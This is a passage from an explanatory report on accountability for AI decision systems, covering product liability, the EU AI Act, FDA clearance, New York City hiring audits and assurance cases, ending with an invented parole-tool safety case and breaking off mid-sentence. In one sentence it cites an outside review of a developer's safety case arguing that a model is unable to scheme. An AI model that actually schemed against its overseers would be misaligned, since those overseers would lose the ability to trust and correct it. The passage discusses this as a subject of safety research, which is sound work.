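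Suing the vendor is also hard. Section 1983 covers private companies only when they act with the state's authority, and selling software to the state usually does not count. The agency theory in *Mobley* depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it does not apply here. A product liability claim failed in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). A New Jersey court had used the Public Safety Assessment before releasing a man who was accused of killing Christian Rodgers days later. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that developed the tool. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither a tangible object nor distributed commercially. The second reason would not protect a company that sells its software, but the first might.

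### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and covers software placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It imposes *strict liability*, so an injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

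The family in the sepsis example could use it as follows:

1. They present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a fall in alerts after the update. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, including its test results, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect. It also does so if the software obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
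3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if such a defect typically leads to such harm.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
5. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the patient would have died even with prompt treatment.

The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the provider owes the family, and no contract with the hospital could limit it. The provider would also remain liable for defects in updates it controls, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A hospital that builds its own model, or substantially modifies a purchased one, can count as the manufacturer. But providers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

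One missed case does not prove a defect, since a model with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40% of cases even when it works as intended. A published error rate would give the court a benchmark for the product. In the example, the fall in sensitivity from 60% to 35% is much better evidence of a defect than the death alone.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It does not cover a lost job opportunity, discrimination or time in prison. Of the four fields, it will therefore matter mostly in medicine.

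The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a breach of duty had caused the system's output. The directive would not have created new grounds for a claim, but it would have covered harms that national law already recognised, including discrimination in hiring. Without it, a rejected job applicant has to rely on national rules of evidence and data protection rights.

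Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the proposed AI Liability Directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari, who said that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Neither argument settles the matter, because the new product rules already treat software that injures someone much like the charger, and the AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The harms that the product rules leave out are a better argument for new legislation. These may also include harm during testing and before commercial release, which Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, identifies as part of the debate. Under the product rules, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that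 it never put the product on the market or into service.

### Naming the owners

A deployer does not have to wait for a court to allocate responsibility. It can name an owner for each decision that could have prevented the error:

| Decision | Possible owner in a hospital | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Medical director | To reject a proxy or cancel the project |
| **Threshold** | Head of the sepsis programme | To change it, and to block an update until someone has retested it |
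| **Monitoring** | Head of clinical quality | Access to all scores and outcomes, and staff to check them |
| **Shutdown** | Senior doctor on duty | To switch the system off at any hour without the provider's consent |

Naming an owner without these powers only adds another person to blame. The hospital can check the arrangement before launch by describing the faulty update to each owner and asking what they would have seen, on which day, and what they could have done. It can also call the doctor on duty at 3 a.m. and ask for a practice shutdown.

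The contract has to support these powers. It should require the provider to give notice and test results before every update, and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one. It should also give the hospital's auditors access to the system and require the provider to report serious errors that occur at other sites. The hospital should refuse any clause that makes it pay for the provider's mistakes.

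Insurance provides money for victims, and an insurer may demand error rates before it sets a price. But a general policy may not cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy would cover the sepsis case.

Incident reporting works only if staff are willing to report. *Designing for Accountable Agents* cites research in which people who expected to be held to account became more cautious about change and took fewer risks. A nurse who expects punishment may also keep quiet about a near miss. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. A hospital could offer staff similar protection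 while still holding the people responsible for the threshold and monitoring to account.

### Would strict liability lead to more testing?

Supporters of strict liability argue that a provider will test more if it pays for the injuries it causes. Suppose an extra test costs €2 million and would prevent 50 injuries, each causing €100,000 of harm. A provider that pays for every injury avoids €5 million in damages by running the test. If it pays only when a court finds it careless, victims first have to discover that the test was possible and persuade the court that leaving it out was unreasonable. But strict liability has this effect only if enough victims claim. If one in five does, the test saves the provider €1 million in damages, which is less than the test costs.

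Opponents reply that liability can drive out useful systems. Suppose software causes 50 injuries that no test could prevent, but averts 200 others. The provider owes €5 million for the injuries it causes and receives nothing for those it averts unless hospitals pay more for the software. If it earns only €4 million before damages, it will withdraw the software, and there will be 150 more injuries.

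Research on medical devices suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that laws limiting healthcare providers' liability were associated with fewer new device patents, perhaps because doctors who risk being sued want safer equipment. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in implants fell sharply when companies supplying implant materials in the United States faced a surge in liability risk. These suppliers earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost them. A company that sells a general-purpose language model may be in the same position, and could respond by forbidding the model's use in diagnosis.

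The European rules reduce this danger because they require a defect, so a provider that tested its software well and stated its error rate honestly would not automatically pay for every missed case. For physical injuries, especially where no clinician reviews the output, the argument for this kind of strict liability is stronger than the argument against it, since the provider controls the tests and updates and can spread the cost through its prices.

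The 50 people injured even by well-tested software would then often get nothing. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the vaccine market. Congress created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove a defect. A charge on each use of autonomous diagnostic software could pay for the same protection, as long as careless providers remained liable for the injuries they could have prevented.

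## Legal checks before deployment

Liability rules apply only after a faulty system has harmed someone. Some laws also require evidence before anyone uses a system, but the kind of evidence varies widely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most new diagnostic software with an older product, New York City requires a count of whom a hiring tool selects, and the European Union lets many providers certify their own systems.

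### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Most diagnostic software qualifies this way. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in *Annex III* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which includes recruitment, emergency patient triage, remote biometric identification and assessing a person's risk of reoffending.

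| Use | Route | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic software** | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| **Emergency patient triage** | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| **Screening job applicants** | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| **Reoffending scores for parole** | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| **Facial recognition in a crowd** | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| **Forecasts of where crime will happen** | Not high-risk | Never |

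The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a collection of examples, confirms that the Act's high-risk list covers risk tools that inform parole decisions. The list also covers tools that rate a victim's risk of further domestic violence, such as Spain's VioGén. Software that forecasts crime by place is not on the list if it does not link its predictions to identifiable people. A provider of software like PredPol would therefore have none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. This is a weak point in the Act, because its data rules include a warning about systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, and patrol software is a standard example.

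The dates in the table reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many systems will escape the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model to new customers without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could still be on sale years later without any assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off major improvements, which would end it.

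### What the provider has to show

The main duties appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text:

| Duty | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk management** | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, and reduce them until the rest is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
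| **Testing** | Test before release, against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | What the thresholds should be |
| **Data** | Use representative data, state what they are supposed to measure, and look for biases and gaps | How good a proxy has to be |
| **Logging** | Build the system to record events automatically | Whether reviewers record their reasons |
| **Human oversight** | Let people understand, override and stop the system | How many errors reviewers must catch |
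| **Accuracy** | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions | What level is appropriate |

Some of these duties address problems that ordinary testing misses. The provider of a parole tool would have to write down that the tool's data cover rearrests, while the board cares about reoffending. Deployers would learn the tool's expected accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, so they could compare products before buying.

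The Act's lack of minimum figures matters more, because it leaves providers to choose their own thresholds. If the provider of a cancer detector decides beforehand that a sensitivity of 60% is enough and then measures 62%, it has tested against a threshold set in advance, as the Act requires. Whether 60% is judged appropriate depends on who examines that choice.

The oversight duty has a similar gap. Providers must enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but in the experiments described earlier, trained doctors who knew about the problem still followed planted errors. The 2026 amendments also softened a general training duty, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it is sufficient.

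### Biometric matches and crime prediction

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. But if the same strong resemblances mislead both reviewers, the figure could be close to 20%. A police force can measure the actual figure by giving pairs of reviewers known false matches.

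EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration and border control if legislators consider it disproportionate. The exception covers the setting where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

The Act also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A tool that named likely burglars from their addresses and debts would be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow and does not apply when the system supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission counts a past conviction as such a fact, so ordinary parole tools are high-risk but legal. A rule like Louisiana's would be a harder case, because the score itself blocks the hearing, leaving no human assessment for it to support.

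The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a reoffending score that falls outside the ban, about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. The tool also relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. The Act's data and accuracy duties cover these faults, but they would have prevented them only if someone had checked the tool competently before its release.

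### Who checks the provider's work

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring tools and reoffending scores check their own documents and quality controls against the EU AI Act's requirements, without an outside assessor. Diagnostic software is usually assessed by a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

A provider of facial recognition may assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that the EU has officially adopted. Otherwise, it may have to use an outside assessor, which for police systems is a public authority. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside checks, because more providers could choose to assess their own systems.

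The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for harmonised standards in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation. The others are still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, so the standards will largely determine how demanding the Act is in practice.

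The European Commission's *Article 27* requires deployers that are public bodies, or private organisations providing public services, to assess how a listed system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. They must then notify a supervisory authority of the results.

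A parole board would have to carry out this assessment, but a private employer usually would not, and a hospital would not if its diagnostic software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The assessment does not have to include an error rate measured on the deployer's own cases, so a board could describe its complaints procedure carefully without knowing how often the score is wrong. The deployer also does not need the authority's approval to start.

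There is little evidence yet on enforcement. The Act's first bans became enforceable in August 2025, but early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under them. This may mean that organisations are complying or that authorities are not checking for violations.

### Too much regulation or too little?

Critics of the Act disagree about whether it requires too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates high-risk systems. On this view, the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only delayed companies' duties, and small firms will find it expensive to document risks, data and tests for every product.

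Civil rights groups object to the delay because employers and public bodies will keep using these systems in the meantime. They also dislike how much the rules let providers assess their own systems. The EU's data protection authorities opposed a plan to stop registering systems whose use is listed as high-risk but whose providers had judged them not to be. The final regulation kept registration but simplified it.

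Both sides have a point about the missing figures, because a provider cannot easily budget for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a rejected applicant cannot easily show that a system fell short of it. A delay is reasonable if the standards bodies use it to specify measures and minimum sample sizes. If they produce only rules about documents, providers will pay to comply with the Act, but the people it is meant to protect will gain little.

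### Medical devices in the United States

American law starts from whether new diagnostic software resembles something already on the market. Most AI devices pass through a procedure called *510(k) clearance*:

1. The provider chooses an earlier legal device, known as the *predicate*.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. If the technology differs, it supplies data showing that the new device is as safe and effective and raises no different safety questions.
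4. The FDA reviews the evidence and decides whether the provider may sell the device.

This check is more independent than the self-assessment that the EU allows for hiring tools, because the FDA reviews the device. But the predicate may itself have passed by comparison with an older device. In a 2023 study of these chains of comparisons, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger found that more than a third of cleared AI devices traced back to devices that did not use AI. A device without a suitable predicate needs a fuller review, and the FDA authorised the autonomous eye test IDx-DR this way.

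Regulators sometimes clear AI medical devices without tests on patients. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 of the 521 had a randomised trial. Some of the 226 may have had unpublished data, and software that only measures an organ may not need a trial. But buyers of software that influences treatment cannot treat clearance as proof that it improves patients' outcomes.

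*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices after authorisation and found that 60 had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation had more recalls, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The other 94% of devices had no recalls, but this is only mildly reassuring because someone has to notice a fault before a device is recalled.

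Since 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The provider submits a *predetermined change control plan* listing the intended changes, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA approves the plan, the provider can release updates covered by it without a new application. For the sepsis software in the previous section, a good plan would have required the provider to rerun old cases at each hospital's threshold. A plan that required only an AUC check could have allowed the faulty update, because lowering every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

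Some medical software needs no clearance. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it does not analyse images or signals and the professionals can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA loosened its approach further in its January 2026 guidance, and now generally does not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

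This exemption depends heavily on human review. A doctor may read the reasons for a recommendation and still miss that it is wrong, as the experiments with cited sources showed. The FDA could ask providers to measure how often doctors catch the software's errors before the providers rely on the exemption.

### New York City's bias audit

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested its results within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

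The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens 500 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 200 | 70 | 35% | 1.00 |
| **White women** | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.86 |
| **Black men** | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.71 |
| **Black women** | 50 | 8 | 16% | 0.46 |

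Comparing only men and women would hide most of this gap. The tool selected 95 of 300 men and 53 of 200 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.84. The city therefore requires ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median.

The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the figure of 0.46 and keep using the tool unless another law prohibited it. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The figure may also be imprecise. With 50 applicants, the selection rate for Black women has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

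The audit does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley sued Workday. A tool could reject everyone over 50 and still have perfect ratios for sex and race. The audit also does not measure whether the people selected do the job well. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if its own applicants are very different.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, which covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and outsiders cannot see how they decided.

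Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. Relying on complaints works badly when applicants do not know that software rejected them.

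### Colorado and California

Colorado planned a broader check but repealed the law before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

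Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the law also removes the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people about automated decisions. People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, ask a person to reconsider. This moves most of the checking from before the decision to after it.

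That will help an applicant whose file contains a false conviction. It will do much less about a tool that rejects qualified older people at a higher rate, because each person sees only their own rejection. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also criticises the many exemptions and the lack of a right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Businesses objected that the old version was costly and vague. Removing its assessments saves them work, but it also gives applicants less reason to assume that anyone tested the tool.

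California relies on two sets of rules. The first is its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, which confirm that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the data for four years. They do not require a bias test, but a court can consider whether the employer ran one and what the results were. This gives employers a reason to test without prescribing a method, though an employer that expects bad results might choose not to test.

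From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will also require larger businesses to notify people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in hiring. A business can avoid these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An inspector could check much of this from records of what reviewers opened and how long they spent, since recruiters who approve 200 rankings in ten minutes are not considering other information.

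### Public bodies

Governments have set separate rules for their own systems. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 lists minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. Federal agencies must test such a system in realistic conditions, complete an impact assessment, monitor results, train operators, ensure human oversight, offer an appeal and consult the people affected. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by giving a written reason. The memorandum does not bind the states, so it does not apply to Louisiana's parole scores.

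Legal checks can fail when an agency deploys a system before completing them. In a January 2026 disclosure, the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces, as high-impact and already in use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had started using it on real people in May 2025. Its entry indicated that the impact assessment, which is meant to establish whether the app should be used, was still unfinished, although the April deadline had not yet passed.

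Before a Canadian federal department automates an administrative decision, it completes a scored questionnaire about the system's possible harms and its safeguards, and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person has to make the final decision at levels III and IV.

Suppose a system scores 58% of the possible risk points, which puts it at level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the questionnaire deducts 15% of the risk score. The score falls to 49%, which is level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Because some of the safeguard points come from having documented procedures, a department could qualify to automate the final decision partly through paperwork, without showing that the system makes few errors.

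Publication at least lets outsiders see the answers when departments comply. In 2024 a register compiled by researchers at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools in the federal government, but the government had published fewer than 30 assessments. Many of the tools did not need one, because the rule covers only certain decisions and exempts older systems. As with New York's audits, it is hard to tell an exempt system from one that a department neglected to assess.

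British police work under both general law and professional guidance. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The developer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the force of its own duty to check. National guidance now tells forces to complete data protection and equality assessments before they use the cameras.

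A police force can complete the assessment without testing the software properly. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Essex Police's equality assessment had relied partly on the developer's claims about bias. The force paused its cameras only after the Cambridge field test described earlier found a racial difference. Police inspectors found that officers were submitting poor images for searches of stored photographs, which an assessment of the software alone would not have revealed.

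### Model, paperwork or decisions

The regimes differ most in what they actually examine before a system affects someone:

| | Model | Paperwork | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, hiring and parole** | Provider's own tests | Provider's declaration; some deployers' rights assessments | Not required |
| **FDA clearance** | Tests that the FDA reviews | Comparison with an earlier device | Only if the evidence includes a study with users or patients |
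| **New York City** | Not required | Published summary | Selection rates by sex and race |
| **Colorado from 2027** | Not required | Notices and documentation | Individual corrections and reviews, afterwards |
| **US federal agencies** | Realistic testing | Impact assessment | Monitoring and appeals, afterwards |
| **Canada** | Testing for bias and errors | Scored questionnaire | Depends on the risk level |
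| **British police** | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Data protection and equality assessments | Not required |

A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would do very well in New York's audit, since with enough applicants every group would have an impact ratio close to 1. In Colorado, an employer could use the tool as long as it provided the required notices and reviews. In the EU, an honest provider would find that the tool failed any sensible accuracy threshold, but nobody else would have to look at the result before the tool went on sale. The FDA would be unlikely to authorize diagnostic software that gave random results, because a reviewer outside the company would see its error rates.

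New York City's bias audit would be more likely than a test of average accuracy to detect a hiring tool that predicts well but discriminates by race. Neither test can replace the other, and an employer could run both on the same batch of past applications.

Examining a system's decisions before deployment is harder, because it has not made any real ones yet. A law can address this by requiring a silent trial or by approving the system in stages. Utah's agreement with Legion Health comes closest to such a check. It sets in advance how often the software must agree with physicians, and measures this on real prescriptions while a physician still reviews each one. Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure, but it lets the state refuse to widen the software's authority if the software misses a threshold set before the company saw the results.

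## A pre-deployment case worked through

The legal checks in the previous section cover a system's model, its paperwork or its decisions, but rarely all three. An *assurance case* combines them into one structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

### How an assurance case works

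The writers start with a top claim and divide it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also record *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false or unsupported.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds a safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the engineers define each of those terms. Three sub-claims cover the hazards on their list: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. But experience with earlier pumps had revealed a risk of allergic reactions, which was missing from the list, so the engineers have to add a fourth sub-claim.

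A defeater can *rebut* a claim by showing that it is false, or *undercut* it by showing that the evidence does not support it. Suppose a parole board claims that prisoners with low risk scores are rarely violent after release. A study that found many violent offences among them would rebut the claim. Evidence that police solve few violent crimes would undercut it, because a low number of arrests would then be weak evidence that these prisoners are rarely violent. Hawkins lists five ways to answer a defeater: show that it is wrong, change the system or the argument, add evidence that justifies confidence, control how people operate the system, or monitor for the problem after launch.

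### From nuclear reactors to machine learning

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, regulators set a goal and operators show how they will meet it. Detailed rules, by contrast, can fall behind a fast-changing technology.

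The University of York adapted the method to machine learning in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, and a failure at one can send developers back to an earlier one:

1. Define what the model must do for the whole system to be safe, and where it will run.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements, such as true and false positive rates.
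3. Specify and collect the data, keeping a separate set for the final check.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it against the requirements on the separate set.
6. Install it in the wider system and test it there.

The third stage can affect the results as much as the choice of model. AMLAS cites a study of eye disease in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists agreed on the correct answers through discussion instead of by majority vote. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for software that brakes a car for pedestrians. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis.

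AMLAS covers only the machine learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk as given. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* notes that arguments of this type do not fully cover how clinicians work with the software. The BIG argument partly fills this gap by adding arguments about the wider system and ethics. A parole tool needs both additions, because much of the harm depends on what the board does with the score.

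### Confirmation bias

In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. A safety case completed shortly before had found the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, said in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the case had missed obvious risks and that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years.

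Critics consider this a weakness of the method itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. The best-known critic is the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) examines how regulators use safety cases. *The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, adds that reviewers have the same bias and argues for detailed rules based on past experience instead of safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of this bias.

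Supporters of safety cases concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the method's value poor, but they also consider the value of any safety activity hard to measure. Detailed rules are a weaker alternative for AI than for bridges or boilers because there is less experience to base them on.

Several remedies make someone look for reasons why the system is unacceptable:

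- **A countercase.** *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a documented search for defeaters and a case for the opposite of the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise calls for a "negative case", because building a safety case is motivated reasoning.
- **A card for each doubt.** Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose recording who raised a doubt, where it applies, how the developer answered it, what risk remains and what would reopen it.
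- **Outside review.** In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on an AI developer's published case. They found undefined terms, including "severe harm", and unresolved defeaters.
- **An early start.** Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want developers to begin the case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. A case written at the end can only defend what already exists.

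Reviewers can also look for familiar bad arguments. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of an owner who considers a drone safe after 100 flights without a problem. By the rule of three, those flights rule out only a failure rate above about 3%. Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. Renaming them would probably help less than setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

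### An invented parole tool

All the figures in this example are invented. A state wants to use a risk score in parole decisions. Of the prisoners it releases, 10% commit a violent offence within three years. The tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, so 1,000 released prisoners divide as follows:

| | Commit a violent offence | Do not | Total | Share who offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
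| **High score** | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| **Low score** | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |

If the board refused parole to everyone with a high score, it would keep 180 harmless people in prison to stop 60 who would be violent. Someone who considers a violent offence more than three times as bad as a wrongful refusal might accept that. But the 25% rate of violence is an average for the whole group, and a hearing can reveal which prisoners have changed, so the score cannot justify refusing anyone.

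A low score might justify an earlier hearing. Suppose the board hears low scorers three months sooner but still decides every case itself. If it releases 1,000 of them three months early, they gain 250 years of freedom in total. If offences are spread evenly over the three years, about four of the 1,000 would commit a violent offence in the extra time.

The tool's accuracy does not determine whether that exchange is acceptable. Habli argues that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in such judgements. Here the people affected include prisoners and victims of violence. If the state consults them and accepts the exchange, the top claim is that the board may use this version of the tool for two years, only to bring low scorers' hearings forward by three months.

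### The seven claims

Seven sub-claims support the top claim. A measured rate passes only if the unfavourable end of its 95% confidence interval meets the pass mark, so a lucky result from a small sample is not enough.

| Claim | Pass mark | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target:** arrests are a fair proxy for violent offences | The share of offences leading to arrest differs by no more than a fifth between ethnic groups | Arrest records compared with a victim survey | Chair of the parole board |
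| **Error:** low scorers are low-risk | At most 7% of them offend; sensitivity is at least 50% | Records of 3,700 released prisoners | State's chief statistician |
| **Local validity:** this holds for everyone the tool will score | At most 7% of low scorers offend in each group listed beforehand | The same records, by age, sex, ethnicity and region | Prison service's head of research |
| **Limits:** a score can only bring a hearing forward | Every attempt to delay or cancel one fails; nobody waits longer than under the old rules | Tests of the scheduling software and a trial calendar | Head of scheduling |
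| **Review:** the hearing date does not sway the board | Release rates for early and ordinary dates differ by less than 10 points | 1,600 practice decisions with randomly assigned dates | Board's head of training |
| **Records:** an outsider can reproduce any score | All 300 sampled scores match; staff correct planted errors within five working days | An auditor's replay of the decision logs | Head of records |
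| **Ownership:** a named person can stop the tool | Suspension within an hour, without the provider's help | An unannounced drill | Director of the prison service |

The error claim needs the most data. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 people who offended. Since 10% of released prisoners offend, the state needs records of about 3,700 released prisoners. If it releases 1,500 people a year, it needs about two and a half years of releases, the most recent of which must be at least three years old to show the full outcome. The writers should record the age of the data as a defeater. For the reason given earlier, the tool should not score any kind of prisoner whom the board has never released.

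The limits claim matters because the score is so often wrong. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends placing simpler, well-understood systems around an AI component to guard against its failures. Here the guard is scheduling software that rejects any date later than the existing one.

The guard cannot create more hearings. Suppose the board holds 250 a month and 190 of them are for low scorers. Holding those three months earlier would take 570 extra hearings during the changeover. Without them, other prisoners would wait longer, and the limits claim would fail.

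The review claim answers a less obvious doubt. Even if board members never see a score, they may guess from an ordinary hearing date that a prisoner scored high. A card for this defeater could contain:

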